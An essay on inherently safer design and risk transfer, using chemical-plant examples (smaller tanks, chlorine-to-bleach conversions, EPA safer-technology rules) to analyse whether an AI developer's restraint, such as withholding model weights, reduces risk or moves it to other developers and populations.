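# When an inherently safer AI choice moves risk elsewhere: how to trace it, count it and act on it

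## Inherent safety and the ways a safer choice can move risk

A chemical plant that keeps a toxic liquid in a large tank can switch to a smaller one, so that a leak releases less. The plant still needs as much of the liquid as before, so trucks have to deliver it more often. This moves some of the risk from the plant's neighbors to the people who live along the road.

Engineers call the switch to a smaller tank inherently safer design because it shrinks a hazard instead of building protection around it. The National Research Council's *The Concepts of Inherently Safer Processes and Assessment* (2012) uses the tank to show why designers should ask whether a change reduces risk or moves it elsewhere. AI developers face the same question when they practice restraint, which means deciding not to train, release or deploy a capability, or limiting who gets it. Restraint should reduce harm from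 a developer's own model, but the people who wanted the capability may get it from a less careful developer or from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall. Chemical engineers have a vocabulary for this problem, and much of it applies to AI.

### Removing a hazard instead of guarding it

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a property that can cause harm. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gives as examples the toxicity of chlorine gas, the flammability of gasoline and the spinning blade of a lawn mower. Removing a hazard requires changing the material or the conditions of its use. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from the hazard, which depends on who is nearby and what controls exist. A tank of chlorine beside a school presents the same hazard as an identical tank in a desert, but a much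 greater risk.

In a 1977 lecture in Widnes, England, Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, argued that companies should reduce hazards directly. The lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak", came three years after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. Kletz asked why plants stored such large quantities of flammable and toxic material and ran their processes at such high temperatures and pressures. Companies were putting their effort into safety systems and procedures to manage these dangers, but he wanted them to store less of the material, use less hazardous substances, or find chemistry that works at lower temperatures and pressures.

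Engineers have since sorted such ideas into four strategies, for which Hendershot supplies the examples:

- Minimize: keep less of the hazardous material. A European company that had stored many tons of phosgene, a poison gas, built a process that makes the gas on demand and feeds it straight into the next step.
- Substitute: use something less hazardous. Water-based paint does away with the fire hazard of solvent-based paint.
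- Moderate: keep the material but handle it in a milder form. Replacing pure ammonia with a 28 percent solution in water cut the distance that a dangerous cloud could drift by a factor of up to ten.
- Simplify: take out complexity that leads people into mistakes. Hendershot once worked in a plant whose control room had the same flaw as a badly designed kitchen stove, a layout that practically invites the operator to get it wrong.

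Hazards that remain after these steps need other controls, and the lawn mower shows the usual order. Replacing the mower with a string trimmer (or with sheep, as Hendershot suggests) is an inherent control because it removes the blade. The metal deck over the blade is a passive control, which keeps hands and feet away just by being there. A switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle is an active control because it must detect something and respond. Training the operator to wear steel-toed shoes is a procedural control, which depends on the operator. Passive, active and procedural controls are all add-on safeguards, which contain the hazard but leave it in place.

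Safety measures usually become less reliable as one moves from inherent to procedural, though Hendershot notes that this is not always true. The National Research Council gives another reason to start with inherent measures. Any control can make the worst accident less likely, but a smaller inventory also limits how severe that accident can be.

### Safer than what, and for whom

By 2010 inherent safety had become a political issue. New Jersey and Contra Costa County, California, already required hazardous plants to consider inherently safer processes, and members of Congress had repeatedly proposed national rules. One obstacle was the lack of an agreed definition. The Department of Homeland Security, which worried about terrorists releasing toxic chemicals, asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an arm of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, to write one. The Center produced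 *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010).

In that definition, inherently safer technology "permanently eliminates or reduces hazards". The term is also strictly relative. Anyone who calls a technology inherently safer has to name the alternative, the hazards, their location and the population they could affect, or the claim has no clear meaning. Hendershot's example shows why the hazard needs to be named. When a plant replaces a flammable, toxic solvent with carbon dioxide, the fire hazard disappears, but the new process runs at high temperature and pressure, which are hazards too.

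The need to name a population is less obvious. Suppose a plant can receive a toxic gas either in ten one-ton cylinders or in a single ten-ton truckload. People who live several miles away should prefer the cylinders, because the largest possible release is smaller and less likely to reach them. The operators should prefer the truck, because they would connect and disconnect one container instead of ten, and something could go wrong each time. Both groups are right about their own risk. The Center for Chemical Process Safety therefore requires decision makers to consider the whole life cycle, the full range of hazards, and "the potential for transfer of risk from one impacted population to another". An impacted population is any group exposed to the risk, whether or not its members work for the company or live near the plant.

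Kletz endorsed the definition. He had feared it would read like a company mission statement, and he hoped that the senators who wanted to make inherently safer design compulsory would now see the limits of the approach as well as its strengths. The definition does not include a way to measure inherent safety. A single score would have to weigh fires against explosions and both against slow poisoning, and engineers did not agree on the weights. Two years later the National Research Council listed more than thirty papers that proposed, extended or compared methods of assessment, but still found no consensus.

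### Risk transfer and risk substitution

Throughout health and safety policy, as in chemical plants, reducing one risk can create or worsen another. *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, calls the danger a policy aims to reduce the target risk and the danger it creates or worsens the countervailing risk. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, sets out the four outcomes it distinguishes, which differ in whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

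| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: flood control that leads to worse floods | Risk transfer: cleaner air outdoors, dirtier air for workers inside the factory |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: chlorine in drinking water kills germs but adds carcinogens | Risk transformation: a toxic-waste cleanup spares residents from cancer but kills workers in accidents |

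The examples are adapted from two later works by Wiener, *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) and the slides for *Learning from Research about Risk Regulation* (2014).

In risk substitution, the people who benefit also bear the new risk, whereas risk transfer puts it on other people. When a town chlorinates its water, the people protected from infection also take on the cancer risk, and they can ask whether the trade is worth it to them. Airbags show both patterns. Wiener quotes federal figures from 1997, by which time driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, and passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds saved more people than they killed, but a parent could reasonably object to passenger-side airbags because they put the risk on children.

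Risk transfer is also easier to overlook. Graham and Wiener argued that regulators neglect risks outside their jurisdiction, especially risks to groups with no voice in the decision. An AI developer is in much the same position because it can test and monitor its own model but sees little of what people do with other models.

The chemical engineers' phrase about transfer between populations is broader than Graham and Wiener's category, because it does not require the harm to stay the same in kind. The broader sense suits AI better. A capability that moves from one developer's model to another's may end up hurting different people in a different way, and an assessor would want to count that too. (Risk managers in business have a third meaning, in which a firm hands the burden of a loss to someone else, as with insurance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier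 AI Risk Management*, leave transfer in that sense out of their account because it does not itself reduce harm.)

This does not mean that safety measures usually move risk elsewhere. Whipple wrote in *Redistributing Risk* (1985) that nobody knew how common such shifts were, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without a conspicuous one. Wiener thought that three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, and warned that some claims of tradeoffs are exaggerated. An account of how a measure could move risk is only a reason to check whether it does.

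### The four strategies applied to AI

For an AI system, the hazard is usually a capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks or guiding someone through making a pathogen. Four kinds of restraint correspond fairly well to the four strategies.

Leaving hazardous data out of training is a form of substitution. The developer replaces its full collection of text with one that lacks, say, detailed virology protocols, and if the method works, the finished model has no such knowledge for a user to extract. Ziosi and colleagues liken this filtering to inherently safe design. They report some evidence that it can robustly keep knowledge of complex scientific subjects out of models, but it does not do the same for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is also expensive and makes errors, and it can lower the quality of the remaining data.

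Building a narrower system is a form of simplification. A hospital that wants software to flag fractures on X-rays can commission an image classifier instead of adapting a general-purpose model. The classifier cannot generate text, so it cannot write malware. *Safe AI* (2022) discusses related design choices that make a system's safety depend less on its AI component, so that engineers can sometimes use traditional methods.

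Withholding a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, resembles moderation. The National Research Council counts siting a dangerous plant far from people as a way to moderate its hazard. Similarly, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and offers only hosted access leaves the model just as capable, but outsiders have no copy from which to strip the safeguards.

Limiting deployment is the closest AI equivalent to storing a hazardous chemical in a smaller tank. A developer might offer a model with strong hacking skills only to security teams it has vetted, which minimizes the number of people who can use those skills.

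Withholding weights and limiting deployment are inherent safety measures only in a loose sense. Filtering data or narrowing a system can remove a capability, but these two measures leave it in the model and put it out of most people's reach. The 2010 definition helps here because it requires anyone who calls a measure inherently safer to name the hazard. Compared with releasing the weights, hosted access eliminates the hazard of strangers retraining the model for their own purposes. The model keeps its ability to help with a cyberattack, though, and anyone who stole the weights would have full use of it.

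Refusal training and filters rank lower in the order of controls. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge needed to fulfill them in the weights. A filter is a separate program that checks prompts and answers and blocks the bad ones, something like the switch on the lawn mower. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards that Ziosi and colleagues draw on, ranks such guards below inherent design because guards can fail and people can get around them. For example, one public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on production AI models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others.

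Machine unlearning, which is meant to delete a capability after training, is in practice a guard rather than an inherent control. Determined users can bring the capability back with the right prompts or a little further training, so unlearning doesn't meet the definition's requirement that the reduction be permanent.

### Where the analogy is loose

Several works apply safety engineering to AI, but few concentrate on inherent safety. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), teaches principles of safe design. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "safety by design", which centers on users' safety. This is a looser idea than Kletz's because a product with many added guards could qualify, and a focus on users can miss everyone else the product affects. Ziosi and colleagues come closest to the chemical engineers' approach. They arrange AI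 safety measures by the level at which the measures act, starting with the training data, to follow the hierarchy in Guide 51 as far as it can be applied to AI.

The principle of inherent safety only partly carries over to AI. An engineer can look up the toxicity of chlorine, but what an AI model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, so a developer can rarely prove that a hazard is gone. The order of controls is also less dependable, since data filtering works for some capabilities and poorly for others. A developer therefore cannot assume in advance that the measure at the top of the list will be the most effective. More fundamentally, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that no technical choice about a model can make a system safe by itself. The hazard analysis must also include the people who use the system, the setting and the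 surrounding institutions.

The most important difference for displaced risk is who moves it. A plant manager who orders a smaller tank also arranges the extra deliveries and can count them, but a developer that withholds a model does not choose where its would-be users go and may never find out. Some will give up, and others will find a substitute that was already available. In the second case, the withheld model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it would have added beyond existing models and tools, may have been small.

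## What chemical plants learned from moving hazards off site

In 2006 some members of Congress wanted security rules that would push chemical plants toward inherently safer technology. In a submission to a Senate committee, *Inherently Safer Design and Chemical Plant Security and Safety*, Hendershot and Berger (2006) supported the technology but argued against requiring it. One reason was that a plant that switched to a smaller tank might have to receive its material in many trucks instead of a few railcars. They asked whether the change improved safety or only moved the risk to the transportation system, "where it might even be larger".

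### From a smaller tank to a hundred trucks

Replacing a storage tank with a smaller one can force a plant to take more deliveries by road. A plant can empty a railcar only into a tank with room for the whole load, so if the new tank is too small, the plant has to order by the truckload. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of a pesticide factory in West Virginia, puts the load of a railcar at about ten times that of a truck. At that ratio, the plant would need about ten times as many deliveries to receive the same amount of material.

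The switch also changes where a leak would happen. Many plants have detectors that would pick up a leak on site, and their staff handle only a few chemicals and know them well. A truck can crash anywhere, the roadside has no detectors, and the main responders will be a public hazardous-materials team. Hundreds of chemicals may pass through that team's area, so it may know little about this one. The same spill could therefore do more harm on the road than in the plant. But the smaller tank also shrinks the area that a worst-case leak at the plant could reach, so that area often contains fewer schools, hospitals, nursing homes and jails, which are the hardest places to evacuate.

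Nobody measured this shift in risk. Hendershot and Berger pose the case as a question and give no accident rates. The National Research Council uses it as an illustration and says the outcome depends on the route. It cites Hendershot's testimony and a later report by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, where Hendershot also worked, so the two accounts are not independent. They show that a smaller tank could move risk onto the road, but not how often that happens or how large the effect is.

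Hendershot and Berger also mention two substitutions that went wrong. Chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants do not burn and are not acutely poisonous, and PCBs, once common as transformer fluids, do not burn either. Both seemed safer when industry adopted them because the people who chose them had compared only some of the hazards. Scientists later found that both cause long-term environmental damage and that PCBs are seriously toxic.

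For the tank, we can use invented numbers to illustrate what the outcome depends on. Suppose a plant uses 900 tonnes of a toxic liquid a year from a supplier 500 kilometers away. The plant can take delivery in 10 railcars of 90 tonnes or 100 trucks of 9 tonnes. Suppose also that railcars and trucks both have one accident that spills the whole load for every 100 million kilometers that a loaded vehicle travels.

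| Illustrative numbers | 10 railcars | 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 90 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| Loaded distance per year | 5,000 km | 50,000 km |
| Expected frequency of a spill | Once in 20,000 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Size of a spill | 90 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| Average amount spilled per year | 4.5 kg | 4.5 kg |
| Hose connections per year | 10 | 100 |

The average amount spilled is the number of trips, times the distance, times the accident rate, times the load. The number of trips times the load is always 900 tonnes, so vehicle size doesn't affect the average. Trucks have ten times as many accidents, but each spills a tenth as much.

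Any difference in the average must therefore come from the other terms. If trucks spill their loads three times as often per kilometer as railcars, the trucks' average rises to 13.5 kg. If they spill at the original rate but the road is only 300 kilometers long, their average falls to 2.7 kg. The number of people along the route matters just as much. Trucks with three times the spill rate would still expose fewer people on average if the highway passed a quarter as many homes as the railway. This is why the National Research Council says the answer depends on the route.

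Real accident rates are harder to find. *Toxic Trains and the Terrorist Threat* (Orum, 2007), a report for the Center for American Progress, gives rough figures for chlorine. About 45,000 chlorine shipments traveled by rail in the United States each year. Between 1990 and early 2007, the National Response Center, which takes spill reports for the federal government, recorded more than 160 involving railroads and chlorine, most of them minor. If traffic was steady, that is about one report for every 4,800 shipments. Two of the spills that Orum lists from this period killed people, three near San Antonio in 2004 and nine in Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005. That is one fatal spill in roughly 380,000 shipments, though two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate.

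At those rates, a plant that receives 10 railcars a year would see a reported spill about once in 480 years and a fatal one about once in 38,000. Serious rail accidents are rare, but we can't tell from Orum's figures whether trucks would be better or worse. He gives no matching figures for trucks, and his rail figures count shipments but not the distance each one travelled.

The evidence is better on how far a release could spread. American plants that hold large amounts of toxic gas must estimate the reach of a worst-case release and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency. Smith-Hams (2016), in the Greenpeace report *Chlorine Bleach Plants Needlessly Endanger Millions*, collected these estimates for plants that make bleach from chlorine. Among sites that receive 90-ton railcars, the most commonly reported danger zone had a radius of 14 miles. One site that used 16-ton tank trailers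 reported 5.4 miles, and three that kept chlorine in one-ton cylinders reported between 1.3 and 3 miles.

The railcar therefore holds five to six times as much as the trailer, and its zone covers six to seven times the area. The evidence is weak, because it includes only one trailer site and each plant's estimate depends on its own assumptions, but it suggests that the area in danger grows roughly in proportion to the load. If so, splitting a shipment into smaller loads does little to change the average number of people exposed, provided that accident rates and population densities stay the same.

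The averages leave out the worst case, which depends heavily on the size of the load. An assessor who compares only averages would treat ten small accidents spread over many years as equal to a single accident ten times as large. A town might cope with the small accidents, but the large one could overwhelm its hospitals.

### Why neighbors and operators disagree

In the Center for Chemical Process Safety's cylinder example, distant residents should prefer ten one-ton cylinders, while operators should prefer a single ten-ton truckload. Smith-Hams's figures help explain the residents' preference. Someone living four miles from the plant would be outside the danger zone at all three sites with one-ton cylinders but inside it at the site with 16-ton trailers. The danger zone for a ten-ton truckload would fall somewhere in between, so moving to cylinders could put this resident out of reach of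 even the largest release.

The operators' risk depends mostly on the number of hose connections. Suppose one connection in 10,000 leaks, which is also an invented figure. A plant that uses 900 tons a year would make 90 connections a year with trucks or 900 with cylinders. The operators could expect a leak about once every 111 years with trucks or once every 11 years with cylinders.

The smaller tank creates a similar conflict. Its neighbors benefit because less can leak from it, but the operators have to unload 100 trucks a year instead of 10 railcars. People along the road face a new risk, while people along the railway no longer face one. The total risk to the population could stay the same even if the risk to each group changed a lot.

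The Center for Chemical Process Safety leaves open which group should prevail. It suggests that a plant could rank its options separately for each kind of hazard, then use decision analysis to choose among them for its own situation. The plant has to consider a life cycle that includes where the raw materials come from, how they travel, what customers do with the product and where the waste ends up. The Center says society must ultimately decide which hazards to reduce through inherently safer design and which to manage in other ways.

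Whether a choice is inherently safer can depend on local conditions. Hendershot and Berger give the example of one-story houses, which would prevent falls on the stairs. But when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, many people survived by climbing to an upper floor or an attic.

### What happened when waterworks gave up chlorine gas

The history of chlorine in American water treatment comes closer to a real test. Chlorine gas is a cheap and effective disinfectant, but it is poisonous enough that armies have used it as a weapon. The Blue Plains sewage plant in Washington, D.C., used to receive it in railcars, which could rupture and release a poisonous cloud that drifts for miles. Within weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks, the plant had switched to liquid bleach, which cannot form such a cloud. According to the plant's chief engineer at the time, the change added about 25 cents a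 month to an average household's bill.

In March 2010 the Center for American Progress, a policy and advocacy organization in Washington, published a list of 554 water and wastewater plants that had replaced their most hazardous chemicals since 1999. At least 2,600 plants still used large amounts of chlorine gas. The Center said the conversions had removed the danger of a toxic plume for more than 40 million people, according to Security Magazine's *New Survey Shows Improved Chemical Security* (2010).

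Whether the danger went away or moved depends on what each plant used instead. According to Environmental Protection's *CAP Survey Shows Water, Wastewater Plants Improve Chemical Security* (2010), 235 of the 554 plants treated drinking water, 315 treated wastewater and four treated both. Among the wastewater plants, about 140 switched to ultraviolet light and about 175 to liquid bleach.

A wastewater plant that disinfects with ultraviolet light needs no chlorine, so there is no chlorine hazard to move. Drinking water utilities that use ultraviolet light usually still add some chlorine to keep the water clean on its way through the pipes. A utility that switches to buying bleach no longer stores chlorine gas, but its supplier probably does, because manufacturers make bleach from chlorine. The GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that most of the large wastewater plants it examined had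 chosen delivered bleach or planned to.

Orum reports that critics of the conversions argued at the time that switching to bleach simply shifts the danger to the factories that make it, most of which received their chlorine by rail. If making a utility's bleach takes as much chlorine as the utility used to add directly, the same number of railcars go to a bleach factory instead of a waterworks, and trucks carry the bleach the rest of the way.

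According to Smith-Hams's count, 86 such factories held chlorine gas in bulk in November 2015, and 63.8 million people lived inside their danger zones. The factory with the most people in its danger zone, nearly nine million, was in South Kearny, New Jersey.

Comparing the 40 million people who left the danger zones with the 63.8 million who lived near bleach factories does not show that the conversions made things worse. Most of the bleach factories may have existed before the conversions, and they also supply customers that never used chlorine gas. Some people may appear in both counts because they lived near both a converted waterworks and a bleach factory. The counts are also not fully independent, because Orum ran the survey behind the 40 million figure and helped with the Greenpeace report.

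A danger zone also counts everyone a release could reach under the worst conditions, which is many more people than it would probably hurt. The zone is a full circle around the plant, but the wind carries a gas cloud in one direction. Smith-Hams says that the population figures are not forecasts of casualties. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that a major spill from a chlorine railcar could kill 17,500 people. When a railcar ruptured at Graniteville, nine people died, about 500 went to the hospital and more than 5,000 had to leave their homes. A spill in a large city could be much worse, but most accidents will not happen in the worst place in the worst weather.

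A record of how much chlorine the bleach factories bought before and after the conversions would show any transfer. *Chlorine Supply Chain* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency's profile of the industry, does not contain one. It confirms that many makers of water-treatment chemicals depend almost entirely on chlorine that arrives by rail. It also puts demand from municipal water and wastewater plants at 628 million kilograms in 2022, about 5 percent of national consumption. That would fill roughly 7,700 railcars of 90 tons, so the amount that could move between waterworks and bleach factories is substantial, but a figure for one year cannot show whether any did.

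The number of factories does not clearly show a shift. Orum counted 94 bleach makers in 2007. Smith-Hams's two lists from 2015 and 2016, one of factories with bulk chlorine and one of factories without it, total 97 after a duplicate is removed. The two reports may have defined a factory differently, and a factory can double its output without opening a second site. The danger zones would not show such a change either. A zone reflects the worst possible single release, so a factory that received twice as many railcars each year could report the same radius.

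The evidence therefore confirms how risk could move, but not how much of it did. Converting to bleach removed a real hazard for people near the waterworks, but may have made little difference to people along the railway. Whether the country became safer overall depends partly on where the bleach factories are. If a few isolated factories took over chlorine that hundreds of waterworks had kept in the middle of cities, the total risk probably fell. If the factories were in the same cities, the benefit would be smaller. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the wastewater plants that converted to ultraviolet light.

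### Making chlorine on the spot

The objection about bleach factories applies only if they store chlorine, and they can instead make it as they need it. A factory passes an electric current through salt water, which produces chlorine gas at one electrode and caustic soda and hydrogen at the other. It then combines the chlorine with the caustic soda to make bleach. The chlorine turns into bleach almost as soon as it forms, so there is never much of it in the building. The factory receives salt and ships bleach, and neither can release a cloud of chlorine the way a ruptured railcar of chlorine can.

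A waterworks can run a smaller version of the same process, making weak bleach (about 1 percent strength, against about 12 percent for commercial bleach) and using it on site. This removes both the storage tank and the chlorine deliveries, whereas a smaller tank reduces storage but requires more deliveries. It also reduces ordinary traffic, because commercial bleach is mostly water, which a utility has to pay to truck in. The process does produce hydrogen, which is flammable, but this new hazard is at the plant, where there are staff and equipment to manage it.

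Smith-Hams lists a dozen American factories that made bleach from salt and received no chlorine by rail. One of them, K2 Pure Solutions in Pittsburg, California, built a pipeline to supply chlorine on demand to a neighboring Dow plant, replacing a long rail route. This removed the hazard from the railway, but K2 still kept chlorine on site in tanks of up to 200 tons, and 840,000 people lived in its danger zone.

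Between 2009 and 2012, Clorox, the household bleach company, stopped using chlorine railcars at seven of its American factories, which had 13.6 million people in their danger zones. It now buys strong bleach from other companies. Smith-Hams asked how those companies make it, and Clorox would not confirm that any of them used the salt process. The hazard is gone if they do, but if they buy chlorine by the railcar, it has moved to a place that the public cannot identify. Smith-Hams recommends that companies such as Clorox disclose where their bleach comes from and how the supplier makes it.

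Factories kept buying chlorine partly because of the price. Orum says that bleach made from bulk chlorine was slightly cheaper than bleach made from salt, but only because manufacturers did not pay the full cost of securing the chlorine or insuring against a catastrophe. People near the factory and along the railway bore some of the risk. Orum wanted Congress to make manufacturers carry enough insurance to cover a major release, which he thought would immediately make the safer method competitive.

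The railroads' trade association supported efforts to replace chlorine because an accident could bankrupt a railroad, but federal law required railroads to carry it. A party that receives a transferred risk may have no right to refuse it, even if it understands the risk well.

### Washington's dispute over chlorine trains

After Washington converted its own plant, trains carrying chlorine to other customers still passed through the city, a few blocks from the Capitol. In 2003 Jay Boris of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory told the city council that an attack on one tank car during a large outdoor event could cause up to 100,000 casualties. The council banned rail shipments of toxic substances through the city, which would have forced the trains to go around it.

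The Bush administration backed a lawsuit against the ban, arguing that a local government had no authority to reroute trains. Smith-Hams, citing a September 2005 news report, says a court later ruled the ban unconstitutional because it interfered with interstate commerce. But in April 2007 Orum described the litigation as still ongoing. According to Orum, judges in the case urged the administration to develop a national strategy for making, using and transporting such chemicals.

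Rerouting transfers risk. The ban would not have reduced the amount of chlorine on the railways, and the trains would have gone through other towns, whose residents were not represented on Washington's council. The ban could still have been a good idea, because a detour through open country could expose far fewer people. But a detour is usually longer, which gives each train more chances to have an accident. If it doubled the distance and halved the number of people along each mile, the average exposure would be about the same.

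The city also could not solve the problem by persuading one customer to convert, because trains would keep carrying chlorine to the others until they converted too. Cleveland and Indianapolis had stopped using chlorine railcars at their own waterworks, but Orum notes that both remained at risk from trains bound for cities that had not, such as Minneapolis and Nashville. No law required customers to use the nearest supplier or railroads to take the safest route.

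### How displaced AI activity differs from a supply chain

Even with these gaps in the record, chlorine is much easier to follow than an AI capability. A waterworks knows how much water it has to disinfect, so before it converts, it can calculate how much bleach it will need and how many trucks will deliver it. It signs the contract with the supplier and can ask for bleach made from salt. Clorox knew who its suppliers were, even though they were hidden from the public.

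An AI developer that withholds a capability has no contract with whoever provides it instead, so it cannot choose a safer provider for the users it turns away the way a waterworks can choose a safer supplier.

The amount of activity is also less predictable for AI. A utility has to disinfect its water whatever method it uses, so most of the demand survives the change. Demand for an AI capability may shrink if the alternatives are worse or harder to find, or grow because someone who downloads a free model can use it more than they would have used a paid service. Any number of people can also copy an open-weight model, whereas a railcar of chlorine can go to only one customer. The calculation that turned 10 railcars into 100 trucks therefore has no direct equivalent for AI.

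When an AI company holds back, its rivals can also change their behavior in response, whereas a truck's accident rate does not depend on why a chemical plant ordered it. A competing developer might rush out a product to win the customers the cautious company turned away, or it might take the caution as a reason to wait. The cautious company controls neither response, and either would change the risk.

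Washington's position was closer to that of an AI developer, since it had removed its own hazard and could not control what others did. But the trains to other cities had been running before Blue Plains converted, so the conversion had not caused them. A developer that sees people misusing a rival's model cannot tell so easily whether they switched because of its own restraint or would have used that model anyway.

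## Setting the boundary and the comparison case

Suppose an AI developer has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The developer had planned to publish the weights, as it did with earlier models, but its security team now wants to keep them on its own servers and offer only hosted access. To judge whether this would reduce risk or move it elsewhere, the developer first has to write down what it is comparing.

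### What to write down first

The chemical engineers' definition requires naming an alternative, a hazard, a location and a population. An AI developer should also name a time period, because competing models improve from month to month.

| | Smaller tank | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Install the smaller tank | Keep the weights private and offer hosted access |
| Alternative | Keep the large tank | Publish the weights |
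| Hazard | Toxicity of the liquid | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Populations | Neighbors, operators, people along the road and the railway | Organizations that attackers could target, including those attacked with other developers' models |
| Period | Working life of the tank | Twelve months from the planned release |

The alternative has to be specific. "Not releasing" could mean deleting the model, delaying publication by six months, or selling access to anyone who pays. These options would exclude different users, so they would move different amounts of risk.

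The hazard should be just as specific. The Center for Chemical Process Safety gives the example of calling one technology inherently safer than another "with respect to the hazards of acute toxicity and flammability of the vapor". The developer could similarly claim that keeping weights private is inherently safer than releasing them with respect to strangers removing the safeguards, but not with respect to theft, because there is no need to steal weights that anyone can download for free.

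The choice of period affects the answer because a published model remains available after it has lost its lead over its rivals. The new model might be the best hacking tool that anyone can download during its first month, but within three years it will probably be one of many. Twelve months is a judgment, so the developer should check whether six or twenty-four months would change its decision.

It should also do this work early. The Center says the best opportunities for inherently safer design come before a technology is built into an industry. For an AI developer, that means before it publishes any weights.

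### How far the boundary should reach

The Center tells engineers to look beyond the life cycle of a material to the "entire footprint" of a process. That footprint includes suppliers' and customers' technology, as well as risk in other places and economic sectors, because the aim is to manage risk well across society.

For the cyber model, the suppliers might include another company whose open-weight model the developer built on. If so, other people can build on the same model, and keeping the new weights private may hold them back less than the developer expects.

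The users include security researchers who want to run the model on confidential code they can't send to an outside server. Without the weights, they may use a weaker model and miss flaws, or use one from a less careful developer. The footprint also includes hospitals and water utilities that have never heard of the model but run software it could break into.

A boundary this wide could make the assessment endless. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar problem when it began requiring some plants to study safer alternatives. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017), it told plants to focus on substitutes already in commercial use and did not expect them to research new chemistry. An AI developer could similarly limit its assessment to models that are already available or that a named company is likely to release within the period. It could also leave out any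 effect too small to change the decision.

The developer should set the boundary before it sees the test results, because a developer that wants to publish is tempted to leave out inconvenient populations. EPA had a similar concern when it rejected a proposal to apply its 2017 requirement only to plants whose worst-case accident could reach many people. Plants may choose among several methods of modeling how a gas cloud spreads, and two similar plants can get very different answers. EPA feared that some plants would switch methods to escape the requirement without making anything safer.

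### How American chemical rules treat transferred risk

EPA's requirement is called a safer technology and alternatives analysis. The 2017 version covered about 1,560 refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. Every five years they would have to consider inherently safer options first, then passive, active and procedural ones. They would also have to judge whether the inherently safer options were practicable, but they would not have to adopt any.

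The current federal rules, published online in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), still define practicability as "the capability of being successfully accomplished within a reasonable time", taking into account environmental, legal, social, technological and economic factors. The next sentence reads, "Environmental factors would include consideration of potential transferred risks for new risk reduction measures."

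The rule names transferred risks. EPA took most of the definition from Contra Costa County, California, but added this part itself. Some commenters wanted to delete it, and one thought it showed a bias toward industry. EPA kept it because replacing a chemical or redesigning a process can create new hazards.

The rule does not define a transferred risk, though, or specify how far a plant should look for one. Its main provisions cover only the plant, because the definition of a regulated site excludes transportation. The rule applies to a delivery truck while it is connected to the plant for unloading, but not while it is on the highway. If a smaller tank means 100 truckloads a year, the plant must manage the risk from 100 hose connections. The plant considers the risk on the road only when it decides whether the smaller tank is practicable. That risk can count as a reason to keep the large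 tank, but the rule does not require the plant to reduce it.

This boundary also limits what the accident records can show. EPA repealed the requirement in 2019, after finding that places with similar local rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. It later decided that New Jersey, its main comparison, had too few accidents (zero to two a year) to support a conclusion. Even with more accidents, plant records could not have shown whether risk had moved to the roads.

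In 2024 EPA brought the analysis back for refineries and chemical plants. It set stricter rules for plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in an alkylation process, and plants that had recently had a reportable accident. These plants would have to assess practicability and then adopt at least one protective measure, which did not have to be inherently safer. The deadline is May 10, 2027.

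EPA now wants to undo most of this. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal the agency signed on February 10, would drop the practicability assessment and the duty to adopt a measure. Only new processes in EPA's strictest regulatory tier would need the analysis of alternatives. The law firm Spencer Fane reported on August 7, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was expected later in the year.

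The main reason for the proposal is cost. EPA estimates that the duty to adopt a measure would cost $168.7 million a year, while accidents at the affected plants caused an average of $277.6 million a year in damage. The duty would therefore have to prevent about 60 percent of that damage to pay for itself, and EPA knows of no data suggesting that it would. (The damage figure leaves out some harms that are hard to price.)

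EPA also argues that a safer technology can shift risk, because a plant may not recognize the new hazards until after the change. EPA is mostly concerned that one hazard will replace another inside the plant, which Graham and Wiener would call risk substitution if the same people bear both. EPA supports this argument with earlier public comments and general reasoning, but does not estimate how often such shifts happen or how much harm they do.

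In 2017 EPA treated transferred risk as something for a plant to weigh, but in 2026 it cited a similar possibility as a reason not to require safer technology at all. An AI developer could similarly argue that restraint is pointless because users might go elsewhere. To support that, it would need to estimate how much risk would move, which requires a clear comparison case.

### Three comparison cases for one model

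The comparison case for restraint is what would happen without it. For the cyber model, that means anyone could download the weights. The harm that restraint prevents is the difference in harm between that case and one where the weights stay private. Attackers would still have other tools if the weights stayed private, and the assessor has to decide which ones to count.

The assessor could assume that attackers have no comparable AI model, that they have today's models, or that they will also get the models expected during the period. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. In it, attackers with no AI model manage 20 serious break-ins a month, today's models raise this to 48, and the new weights would raise it to 50. A rival is also likely to publish an equally capable model after three months.

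| What attackers have if the weights stay private | Break-ins in 12 months | Added by publishing (total 600) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 240 | 360 |
| Today's models | 576 | 24 |
| Today's models, then the rival's after three months | 594 | 6 |

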